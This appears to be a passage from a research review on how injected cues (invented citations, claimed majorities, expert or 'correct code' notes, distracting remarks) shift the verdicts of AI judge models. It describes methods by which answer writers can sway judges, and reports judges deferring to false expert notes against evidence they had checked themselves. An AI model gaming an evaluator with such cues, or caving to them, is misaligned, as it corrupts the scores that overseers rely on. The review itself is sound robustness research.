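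The typed decision models rarely change a verdict by chance, so the robustness rate makes them look more robust than they are. The median typed decision model beats the median 2026 language model on robustness rate in eight of the eleven tests where the verdict should stay the same, but on the excess in only three.

Lukassen and colleagues count a bias only when the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 0.05, meaning the judge reacts wrongly to at least 5 of 100 prompts beyond chance. Statistical significance alone would be too easy to reach. Of the 88 pairings of a typed decision model with one of those eleven tests, 81 show a significant effect, but only 43 pass the stricter rule. The table gives how many judges have a bias in each test.

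| Test | Judges of 2024 (of 2) | Language models of 2026 (of 5) | Typed decision models (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either answer | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Irrelevant remark about either assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Padding on the better answer | 0 | 5 | 3 |
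| Padding on the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers in swapped order | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Well-known model's name on the worse answer | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Broken reasoning overlooked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Note on an assistant's social identity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five newer language models have almost stopped reacting to the order of the answers, the best-known weakness of the older ones. All five still react to emotional tone and mark down the better answer when it is padded or has a fake reference. Averaged over the twelve tests, the median 2026 language model reacts wrongly to 9.7 more prompts per 100 than expected by chance. GPT-4o's figure is 8.7, so the newer judges' biases differ from GPT-4o's but are not smaller overall.

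A cue with a zero in the table can still have an effect. Claimed majorities changed a few verdicts for most of the 2026 language models, but not clearly more than 5 in 100. Noise can also hide a bias. Solar Decide shows the fewest biases of the typed decision models, but it changes about one in ten verdicts when it receives the same preference prompt again. This widens its intervals so much that seven of its twelve tests are inconclusive.

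Typed decision models and language models tend to go wrong on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how strongly each prompt tends to change verdicts, separately for the typed decision models and the 2026 language models, and the two sets of estimates correlate at 0.95. The correlation is between overall tendencies, so two individual judges still often differ. When a cue changes one judge's verdict, it also changes the verdict of a given judge of the other kind 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stays the same. The overall strength of a bias can also differ. For example, the two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B follow claimed majorities far more than Qwen itself does. A cheap model can therefore help find risky prompts, but it can't show how biased another judge is.

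The probabilities also show effects that don't change the verdict. For citations, majorities, emotional tone and swapped answers, the median typed decision model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Verdicts changed mostly when the model was unsure. In most tests, cues changed 30% of the verdicts that a model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which changed many confident verdicts too.

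### Scores fall more than they rise

A comparison shows which answer wins, but not whether a cue raised one answer or lowered the other. In a paper mainly about what happens inside judges, Xu and colleagues had seven models score answers one at a time, from 1 to 10. The models include GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several smaller open models, but none from 2026. The answers come from nine benchmarks, and each of the seven kinds of cue has a favorable and an unfavorable version. For example, the judge might read that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, or that 87% found it unhelpful. The answer might also be labeled as coming from GPT-4 or from the much weaker GPT-2.

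Unfavorable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favorable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24. The judges had room to give higher scores, since they were told to score strictly and gave the plain answers between 5.3 and 5.7 on average.

The average for favorable cues includes only the five kinds that raised scores and leaves out favorable majorities and identities, which lowered scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published figures on the full data give an average rise of about 0.23 points for the five kinds and about 0.07 for all seven, so the gap is wider than in the headline numbers.

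Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias in people, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good. Some of the gap may arise because the unfavorable cues are stronger. One of them attributes the answer to an extremist, and it is hard to think of an equally strong favorable cue.

The comparisons by Lukassen and colleagues give mostly similar results, since the 2026 judges also penalize citations, padding and emotional tone. The results differ when a majority is said to favor an answer. This moves most judges at least slightly towards that answer in comparisons, but it lowered the score when Llama-3.1-8B rated single answers.

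## Citations and claimed expertise

In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked an answer more often when it had an invented reference, while the newer judges picked it less often. Writers can also claim authority by quoting an expert, mentioning a degree or just declaring the answer correct, and these claims affect judges differently.

Some studies of authority test AI judges, which assess text that someone else wrote. Others show a model a citation or an expert's claim and have it answer a question itself. These question-answering tests don't measure verdicts, but they can help explain why a citation might count for or against an answer.

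### Kinds of authority cue

The table adds five cues to the wrong answer in the decimal example, which says that 3.11 is larger than 3.8.

| Cue | Example | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Patel's book on computational mathematics, p. 143 | The book doesn't exist |
| Real but irrelevant reference | Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, p. 143 | The book exists but doesn't compare decimals |
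| Named expert | "As Gauss said, 3.11 is larger than 3.8" | Gauss is real, but the quotation isn't |
| Credential | A note that a mathematics professor wrote the answer | Someone would have to ask the professor |
| Claim of one's own expertise | "As a mathematics teacher, I can confirm this" | A language model wrote the answer |

A judge without a search tool can do few of these checks. It might have learned that Darwin's book is about species, or it might detect that a quotation doesn't sound like its supposed speaker. Some cues also belong to more than one kind. The quotations in CALM are invented but attributed to real people, and a note that a professor prefers answer B combines a credential with an opinion about the verdict.

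### Early tests of fake references

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) was an early test of fake references. According to Lukassen and colleagues, it found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human judges and language models. Ye and colleagues add that fake references could make the models' verdicts less accurate.

Ye and colleagues also used CALM to compare three formats of invented citation: web addresses, book references and quotations from famous people. Web addresses had the least influence on all six judges. The researchers suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to the models.

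Ye and colleagues also concluded that judges favor answers with citations. In their case studies, a judge gave an answer's fake citation as a reason for choosing it. These cases show that a judge can favor a citation, but not how often judges do. CALM's robustness rates don't show this either, because they don't record whether a judge changed its choice toward or away from the answer with the citation.

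### From reward to penalty

To find the direction of the effect, Lukassen and colleagues compared how often each judge picked an answer with and without an added citation. They used 150 pairs of answers and all three formats. The table's first two columns of figures show the percentage-point change in how often the judge picks the cited answer. The other three show the judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts for the better answer.

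| Judge | Change, worse answer cited | Change, better answer cited | Accuracy, no citation | Accuracy, worse answer cited | Accuracy, better answer cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
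| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo picks an answer more often when it has a citation. For the median 2026 judge, adding a citation lowers the worse answer's share of verdicts by 22 percentage points and the better answer's by 36. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o also picks answers with citations less often, though the effect is smaller than in the newer models. GPT-4o was one of CALM's original judges, so the claim that judges favor citations may not have been true of all of them even in 2024.

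GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy depends heavily on which answer has the citation. Without a citation, it picks the better answer in 59% of cases. Its accuracy rises to 94% when the worse answer has the citation and falls to 27% when the better answer has it. This 67-point difference means that moving the citation from one answer to the other changes at least two-thirds of the verdicts.

Average accuracy can hide this. If citations appeared equally often on better and worse answers, GPT-6.1 Sol would be right about 60% of the time, almost the same as without them. But suppose a benchmark compares two models on pairs like these, each model has the better answer half of the time, and one of them always adds an invented reference. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, the model that adds references wins 6% of comparisons when its answer is worse and 27% when its answer is better, or about 17% overall. With GPT-3.5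 Turbo as the judge, it wins 59% overall, so the choice of judge changes which of the two equally good models ranks higher.

The median drop is larger for better answers, but they also win more often without a citation, so they have more wins to lose. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that judges are harsher on them. At the median accuracy of 67%, the better answer wins about 67 comparisons in 100 without a citation, and a drop of 36 points removes slightly more than half of those wins. The worse answer wins about 33, and a drop of 22 points removes two-thirds of them.

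In the rerun, when the citation is on the better answer, the median 2026 judge keeps 69% of its verdicts if the citation is a web address, 60% if it is a book and 59% if it is a quotation. When the citation is on the worse answer, the three formats have nearly the same effect. Web addresses are again the least disruptive format, although most judges now react to citations in the opposite direction.

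A quotation adds text to an answer as well as a source. The invented Mandela quotation, for example, repeats word for word the answer that the bird leaves its nest, then adds a reflection on autonomy and growth. A judge might mark the answer down because it is repetitive or because the attribution to Mandela seems implausible. Neither reason applies in the same way to a short reference to an unknown book.

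Typed decision models mostly penalize citations as well. Their median change is −14 points on the worse answer and −26 on the better one. On the better answer, Clef Flash drops by only 3 points, while Perplexity Decider drops by 38, the same as its base model, Qwen.

### Why newer judges might avoid citations

Lukassen and colleagues don't attribute the differences between judges to training, because developers don't publish the training data. One possible explanation is that newer models are more likely to treat references they don't recognize as suspect. Language models sometimes invent references, and if developers train newer models not to, that training could also lead them to discount references in other models' answers.

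The citations in the test may also just look strange. The book reference for the bird question includes the word "topic" followed by a list of keywords, left over from the template. Even a well-formatted reference would be odd there, since the question only asks for the last step of a simple process. The dataset that supplied the 150 pairs also includes role play, translation and programming tasks, where a page number in a book is often no use to the reader. A human editor might cross out such references without checking whether they are real.

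A fake citation seems to lower judges' assessment of an answer in general, not just of its accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models separately which answer was better on each of the six criteria in the judge's instruction. A citation on the better answer lowered the probability of choosing that answer by about 14 points for accuracy, 12 for creativity and 10 for level of detail. Accuracy fell most, but if the models were treating the citation as a factual error, the other criteria should have fallen much less, since a fake reference is hardly a reason to think an answer is less creative. The evidence is weak, though, because most other cues also affected all six criteria about equally, so these models may not separate the criteria well.

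A citation can also change verdicts that look clear. When the citation was attached to the better answer, typed decision models changed about 14% of the verdicts they had originally given with a probability above 0.9. But some of these models are badly overconfident, so a few of those verdicts may have been close.

### What real citations would show

A test with real references could show whether judges avoid only invented sources or citations of every kind. It would need both relevant and irrelevant references. The table shows how often a judge would be expected to pick an answer with a citation, compared with the same answer without one, under three explanations.

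| Explanation | Real and relevant reference | Real but irrelevant reference | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge dislikes the look of citations | Less often | Less often | Less often |
| The judge detects invented sources | No less often | No less often | Less often |
| The judge assesses whether the source supports the answer | More often | No more often | No more often |

A relevant reference can improve an answer by supporting it, so the tester couldn't just check that the verdict stays the same. People would have to rate how much each reference improves its answer.

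Anyone using real references must also choose between famous and obscure ones. A judge without a search tool might accept a reference to a famous textbook and penalize one to a little-known but genuine paper. That penalty is sensible if nine in ten of the references the judge doesn't recognize are invented, but if only one in ten is, it will fall mostly on honest writers. It could therefore be justified when the judge grades a model prone to inventing sources, but not when it grades students' essays. With a search tool, the judge could often check the reference instead of guessing.

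### Claims about who wrote the code

Credentials and claims of expertise have different effects from citations. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges that read a task and a program and decide whether the program is correct. For each of five languages, they took 200 tasks from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They replaced any existing comments with a single one at the top, which doesn't change what the program does. The comment said that an expert or a beginner had written the program, or it said "correct code".

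The table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that four of the judges accepted as correct.

| Judge | No comment | Expert author | Beginner author | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 39.2% | 29.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 18.7% | 13.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 16.5% | 15.1% | 41.9% |

Claiming that an expert wrote the code made little difference. It raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's acceptance of incorrect programs by 2 to 3 points and had almost no effect on the other two judges. A comment declaring the code correct had a much larger effect on all four, even though it named no expert and gave no evidence. It more than doubled the number of incorrect programs that Llama accepted.

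The judges may have taken "correct code" for a label that somebody added after testing the program, as a reviewer could in ordinary programming. This would still be a mistake, because the comment is part of the text the judge is supposed to assess, and the writer of an incorrect program can add it too.

Saying that a beginner wrote the program had the opposite effect, pushing verdicts towards rejection in 95% of cases across all the judges and languages, by an average of 5.6 points. Judges also rejected more correct programs. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 67% of the correct JavaScript programs when they had no comment but only 48% when a comment said a beginner wrote them.

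Reacting more strongly to "beginner" than to "expert" makes some sense. People have a reason to exaggerate their skill but less reason to claim that they lack it, so a claim to be a beginner is more believable. In this experiment, however, neither comment had anything to do with who wrote the program, and the judges could read the whole program. Moon and colleagues also didn't include a neutral comment as a control, so an effect of 2 or 3 points might come from adding any comment. The effect of "correct code" is too large for that to be likely.

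Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict, hoping it would rely less on the comments. This nearly eliminated the effect of the beginner comment on Python programs. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the original instruction. Writing test cases also lowered Gemini's accuracy on programs with no added comment, from about 72% to 67%.

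The judges in this study are older than the 2026 models that avoid citations. They also assess one program at a time, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for comparisons. Newer judges may therefore react differently to claims of expertise, as they do to references.

### Experts and altered sources in legal questions

In *AFL-Law*, a test suite from 2026, models act as a court and decide 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. Adding an expert cue that favored one side but had no legal relevance changed Grok 4-3's verdict in 37% of cases and Llama 4's in 33%. These percentages include any changes due to chance. The task also only resembles judging answers, since the models choose between the parties to a case rather than between two written answers.

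Testers can also attribute an effect to a credential that didn't cause it. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* studies models answering legal questions while someone pushes back. One model ranked second for safety in a standard test that emphasizes authority, but when the pressure came step by step, it kept its answer on fewer than 7% of items. It gave up most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before anyone claimed to be a professional. To measure the effect of a credential, a tester therefore needs a version with the same disagreement and no credential.

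*Sycophants in the Courtroom* also tests models that answer questions, but here the authority is a document. The legal part has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answer without documents, with the real ones, and with altered versions. An alteration might change the date a law takes effect or the area in which it applies. The medical part uses exam questions with supporting passages, which the researchers alter in similar ways, for example by changing a patient's test results. The instructions allow the models to disregard context that seems misleading.

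Verified sources reliably helped the models with medical questions. On legal questions, the models had trouble telling useful sources from misleading ones, and larger models were more easily misled. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions better may also defer more to the text they are given.

Following an altered law is a different mistake from trusting an invented book reference. The reference offers only the appearance of authority, with no text for the model to read. An altered document contains an argument for the wrong answer, and a model that can't recall the real law has little basis for rejecting it. A lawyer given a doctored statute would probably make the same mistake. The result is more worrying when the model answered correctly before reading the document, because it then abandoned correct information it already had.

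### True and false claims with real and invented citations

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) vary whether a claim is true separately from whether its citation is real. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, also tests models that answer rather than models that judge. It contains about 110,000 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim is true or false and appears with a real citation, an invented one, or none. Another language model then marks whether the response contains a factual error.

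Invented citations made all seven models less accurate on true claims, as the table shows.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Increase with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 22.3 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 19.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 10.2 points |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 3.7 points |
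| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 3.2 points |

Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority, but models that deferred to the citations should have accepted true claims more often. On false claims, invented citations lowered the error rates of Llama, Claude and GPT 5.4 mini, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. We would expect more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones if a citation made these models less likely to accept a claim. The newer judges' bias against cited answers could have a similar cause.

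This explanation doesn't fit the two Gemma models or Phi-4 Mini. They made more errors on both true and false claims, so neither trust nor distrust alone can account for their results. Each response also has only one yes-or-no label, so it is hard to tell whether a model denied a fact or made some other mistake, such as a false statement about the source.

Khurana and colleagues say that every model does worst on true claims with an invented citation, but their figures show otherwise for two models. Gemma 3 4B makes errors on 24% of these claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the error rates are 16% and 19%.

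Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. The increase was 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini, not much less than with an invented citation. This could mean that models react to the look of a citation and not to the fabrication, but it could also be because many of the real citations are irrelevant. A real citation in AuthorityBench only has to be a publication that exists, and it often has nothing to do with the claim. Half of the citations come from a different field, and for general knowledge, the benchmark borrows the details of real publications from the other three fields. A model that becomes doubtful when a legal case is cited for a fact about geography may be reacting sensibly to the mismatch.

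For legal claims, it does matter whether the citation comes from the same field. In all seven models, citations from other fields led to more errors on legal claims than legal citations did, and the difference was statistically significant in five. For DeepSeek V3.2, the error rate was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields.

An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in a little-known journal, and the region the author's surname came from didn't matter much either. The wording of the citation mattered more. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful for six.

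## Claimed majorities and stated opinions

A claim that 90% of people prefer answer B directly recommends a verdict, unlike a citation, which supports something an answer says. Testers have given judges several kinds of recommendation, from different people and with different effects.

### Who can add each cue

The table returns to the decimal question, where answer B wrongly says that 3.11 is larger than 3.8.

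| Cue | Example | Who can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority statistic | "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" | The evaluator |
| Stated opinion | "I only skimmed these, but I think B is right" | The evaluator, a reviewer whose note the evaluator passes on, or the user who asks the question |
| Earlier verdict or score | "A previous judge gave answer B 9 out of 10" | The evaluator, often through software that passes results from one grader to the next |
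| Consensus phrase in the answer | "Experts agree that 3.11 is larger" | The policy |

A policy could also include an invented poll, review or score in its answer. Most tests put such claims in the evaluator's prompt instead, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of claims in the answer.

### Majorities in the early tests

According to Ye and colleagues, CoBBLEr showed that claimed majorities can make judges less fair, but its rates don't show how large the effect is because it has no verdicts on the prompt without such a claim for comparison.

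CALM does make this comparison. Its judges kept only 61% to 79% of their verdicts after reading that a majority preferred one answer. The table subtracts these robustness rates from the consistency rates, which again come from a larger set of prompts.

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.791 | 0.925 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.710 | 0.904 | 0.194 |
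| GLM-4 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.194 |
| ChatGPT | 0.688 | 0.906 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.638 | 0.856 | 0.218 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.610 | 0.915 | 0.305 |

Claude 3.5 had the best robustness rate of the six judges against invented citations but the worst against claimed majorities. For four of the six judges, a claimed majority also produced a larger excess than a citation did. ChatGPT reacted slightly more to citations, and GPT-4o reacted about equally to both.

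A judge can evidently recognize a misleading sentence and still follow it. When Ye and colleagues asked two of the judges to look for possible biases in judging prompts, GPT-4-Turbo identified the majority claim every time and Claude 3.5 did so in 92% of cases.

### Majorities in October 2026

Lukassen and colleagues added to all 439 preference pairs a claim that a majority favored the worse answer. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts, and its last column shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the favored answer.

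| Judge | Excess | 95% interval | Change for the favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 11 to 18 | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 0 to 2 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 4 to 7 | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 4 to 9 | +8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 3 to 9 | +9 |

None of the five judges from 2026 meets the researchers' criterion for a bias, which requires the whole interval to lie above 5. But only GPT-6.1 Sol's interval lies clearly below 5. For the other four, the true effect could be above or below 5.

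The excess is a little too low for inconsistent judges such as Qwen. Chance changes in opposite directions should mostly cancel out in the last column, so the majority claim probably moved Qwen and Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards the worse answer on 8 or 9 prompts in 100. That is still much less than the effect of an invented citation on the better answer, which lowered both judges' scores by more than 35 points.

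GPT-4o's excess is also lower than in CALM, at 3 instead of 13. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Lukassen and colleagues put the claim after the answers instead of in the instruction, reduced the judge's randomness and used more questions. CALM also doesn't specify which answer its majorities favored, though in its example they favor the worse one.

### Following the crowd again

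The effect returns in typed decision models. Qwen has an excess of 6, but Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on Qwen, have excesses of 26 and 27. Jev and Kev, two other typed decision models, have excesses of 20 and 19.

One possible reason is that a judge that writes an explanation has a chance to reject the claim. In one test item, someone asks an AI assistant how far the assistant is from Paris. The better answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the worse one says it isn't sure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, but it wrote that popularity doesn't measure accuracy and chose the better one. A typed decision model doesn't write an explanation, so it has no such chance. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also explains its verdicts and still follows majorities. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the missing explanation,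 the additional training, the form of the request or the way they read off the verdict.

The form of the request matters for Clef. When the majority claim follows the answers in one block of text, it raises Clef's probability for the favored answer by 0.26 on average. When the claim is in a separate field labeled as a note, the rise is only 0.07. But the same change lowers Perplexity Decider's shift only from 0.19 to 0.16 and raises Jev's from 0.17 to 0.20, so it isn't a general remedy. Seven of the eight typed decision models pass the threshold for a bias with separate fields, compared with five when everything is in one block.

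### Whether a larger majority has more influence

Ye and colleagues concluded that the size of the claimed majority made little difference. But in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all eight typed decision models kept fewer verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%.

| Judge | Verdicts kept, 60% majority | Verdicts kept, 90% majority |
|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 87% | 80% |
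| Median language model of 2026 | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 92% |

The two studies agree that the size of the majority hardly affects GPT-4o's verdicts. They seem to disagree about GPT-3.5 Turbo, but CALM used only 150 pairs for this test and its judges' verdicts were more random, so it could easily have missed a gradual change. Ye and colleagues also give no intervals or significance tests for the comparison.

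The typed decision models behave more like a judge that treats the claim as a report of real votes than one that dismisses it. A judge that dismissed the claim would keep the same share of verdicts at every percentage, while one that treated it as real votes should react more to 90% than to 60%, because the margin is larger for any given number of voters.

### Approval that lowers the score

In the scoring tests by Xu and colleagues, a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a 1-to-10 scale. This was the largest effect of any cue in the study. The drop ranged from about 1 point on medical research questions to 2.5 on everyday-knowledge questions.

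A note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful also lowered the score. It fell on all nine benchmarks, by an average of 0.46 points (calculated from the published figures). A note that the answer had been carefully revised raised the score by 0.78 points, so a general dislike of added notes wouldn't explain the drop.

The judge seems to have distinguished approval from disapproval, since answers with the approving note scored 1.1 points higher than those with the disapproving one. But both scored lower than answers with no note. Perhaps any mention of reviewers makes Llama-3.1-8B stricter, or perhaps the model reads the approving note as self-promotion because it is attached to the answer. Testing a neutral note that says only that reviewers had read the answer would help separate these explanations. If the neutral note also lowered scores by about a point, the mention of reviewers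 would be enough to explain why the approving note lowers them.

### An expert's opinion against the judge's own checks

A stated opinion needn't claim that anyone else agrees. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test by Hu and colleagues in which adding an observer's opinion to the input changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions. Adding two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%, so more than a third of the effect might come from adding any text.

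Jev could only read what it received, whereas *Grounded but Not Immune* tests judges that can check the facts themselves. These judges grade agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They receive a record of everything the agent did and can run code, query databases and open files to see whether the agent succeeded.

In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge found all 200 records in the database and called the run a success with a confidence of 0.99. The researchers then told the judge that a domain expert had reviewed the run and verified that the agent had definitely failed. The judge made similar checks and found the records again. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence," and called the run a failure with a confidence of 0.70.

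The full study covers four judges and about 980 agent runs, including database and file tasks, web research, command-line work and software repairs. Each judge first graded every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then graded the run three more times with an added note saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note therefore gave the correct verdict only when the judge had been wrong. The table gives the results, with the overturned and corrected shares calculated from the published counts.

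| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned by false notes | Wrong verdicts corrected by true notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |

Across all four judges, false notes overturned about 25% of correct verdicts. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the researchers didn't measure how often the majority verdict changes without a note. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with them.

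Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks much more robust overall, but it may favor its own work, since it produced the agent runs in two of the five datasets. On the other three, false notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's, a smaller gap than across all five.

For every judge, true notes changed verdicts more often than false notes did. This could mean that the judges gave some weight to their own evidence, or just that they were less sure of the verdicts they got wrong. Three language models classified the corrections and attributed only about a third of them to a better investigation. They attributed the rest to the judge reinterpreting evidence it already had or deferring to the note.

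Deference is hard to justify in the database case because the judge had counted the records itself. An expert's word can be good evidence when the judge can't check the work. The same panel of models found that Opus reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 75% of its harmful changes, and Sonnet did so in 67%. The other two judges more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason to agree with the note. Opus was on the panel, so it helped classify its own mistakes.

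The two Claude judges changed their verdicts in response to false notes more often when they took more investigative steps. The opposite was true of the other two judges. The correlations are weak, and hard cases could both require more steps and leave more room for doubt.

### What makes an opinion persuasive

In a further experiment, *Grounded but Not Immune* varies the source and wording of the note. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read records of failed runs and marked which errors the agent had made from a list of seven or nine types. A note then claimed that the run contained every type on the list. The table shows how many of the previously unmarked types the judge marked after reading the note.

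| Source of the claim | Newly marked error types |
|---|---|
| A domain expert | 79.8% |
| A reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source | 61.9% |
| An automated checker | 53.5% |
| An earlier language model judge | 38.1% |

These changes may not be mistakes, because nobody established which errors the runs contained. Attributing the claim to an expert makes it more effective than giving no source, while attributing it to another language model makes it less effective. The notes also differ slightly in wording, so the source may not explain the whole difference. Still, a judge seems to discount an earlier model's verdict without ignoring it. The study also cites research in which judges' scores moved towards a reference score.

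The certainty of a claim also affects the judge. When told that an automated checker had found that the run "definitely" contained the errors, the judge marked 62% of the remaining error types, compared with 22% for "possibly". A note that only told the judge to check for the errors had about the same effect as "possibly".

Even a casual opinion can change a judge's verdict on whether an agent succeeded. The researchers replaced the expert's note with a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished. This overturned 8% of correct verdicts, although the commenter claimed no authority and gave a good reason to ignore the remark. Such remarks could easily reach a judge by accident, for example when an evaluator copies a colleague's comment into the prompt.

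As with the reviewer notes, disapproval generally had more influence than approval. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. For web research, the rates were 53% for claims of failure and 14% for claims of success. Software repair was the exception, with rates of 21% and 36%. The researchers suggest that passing tests in the agent's record may have made successful repairs harder to deny.

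### Warning the judge

An evaluator can tell the judge not to defer to earlier opinions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, adding a one-line warning meant that false notes overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but also that true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. The researchers wrote the warning for a cue they already knew about, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

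Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a similar warning on 500 pairs of chatbot answers with majority claims. They also had each judge check its first verdict for signs of this bias and then decide again. The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the correct answer.

| Judge | No warning | Warning | Review of the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
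| Gemma 4 26B | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% |

Every judge improved at least slightly, but Yin and colleagues don't report how accurate the judges were on the same pairs without a majority claim. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the claim, and the judges may have improved partly because they considered the answers again. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked during the review to look for any bias, but not told which kind, its accuracy stayed at 95.4%.

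### Consensus phrases in an answer

None of these tests adds a phrase such as "experts agree" to an answer. The closest is another test by Yin and colleagues, in which a language model rewrote wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and correct answers with phrases such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer in 99% of cases, and the other two judges did so in 92% to 93%. Each pair has a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one, so the errors could come from a bias toward confident wording or against hesitant wording. Some may also be ordinary mistakes, since the test again has no version without these phrases.

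The same judges were much less accurate, at 51% to 79%, when the wrong answers included invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon. This suggests that a bare claim of certainty is less persuasive than an apparent source. "Experts agree" falls between the two because it appeals to a source without naming one.

Claims in the text under evaluation can affect a judge's verdict. Adding the comment "correct code" to faulty programs made judges accept more of them. *Grounded but Not Immune* found that a note about the verdict had roughly half as much effect when inserted among the agent's own messages as when placed in the judge's instructions. To test consensus phrases directly, researchers could add "most mathematicians agree" to correct and incorrect answers, then put the same claim in the judge's prompt. Comparing the effects would show how much the judge discounts the claim when it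 comes from the answer.

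## Irrelevant details and rich content that hides errors

A judge is distracted if it reacts to a remark that has nothing to do with either answer, such as that Assistant B loves pasta. A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it contains so much plausible material. The judge can't just ignore this material, because it is relevant to the question and detail is often a sign of a good answer.

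### Remarks about food

In the distraction test by Koo and colleagues, where judges read that one of the two systems likes to eat oranges and apples, eight of the 16 models exceeded the 25% threshold. Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant, three fairly small open models, picked the system mentioned in the remark about 80% of the time. We would expect a perfect judge to pick it about 50% of the time, so these three probably favored it.

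ChatGPT picked the system described in the remark in 6% of cases, and GPT-4 never did. Koo and colleagues call ChatGPT robust, but by the same reasoning, a judge that ignored the remark would pick that system more often than either model did. Both models may have avoided it.

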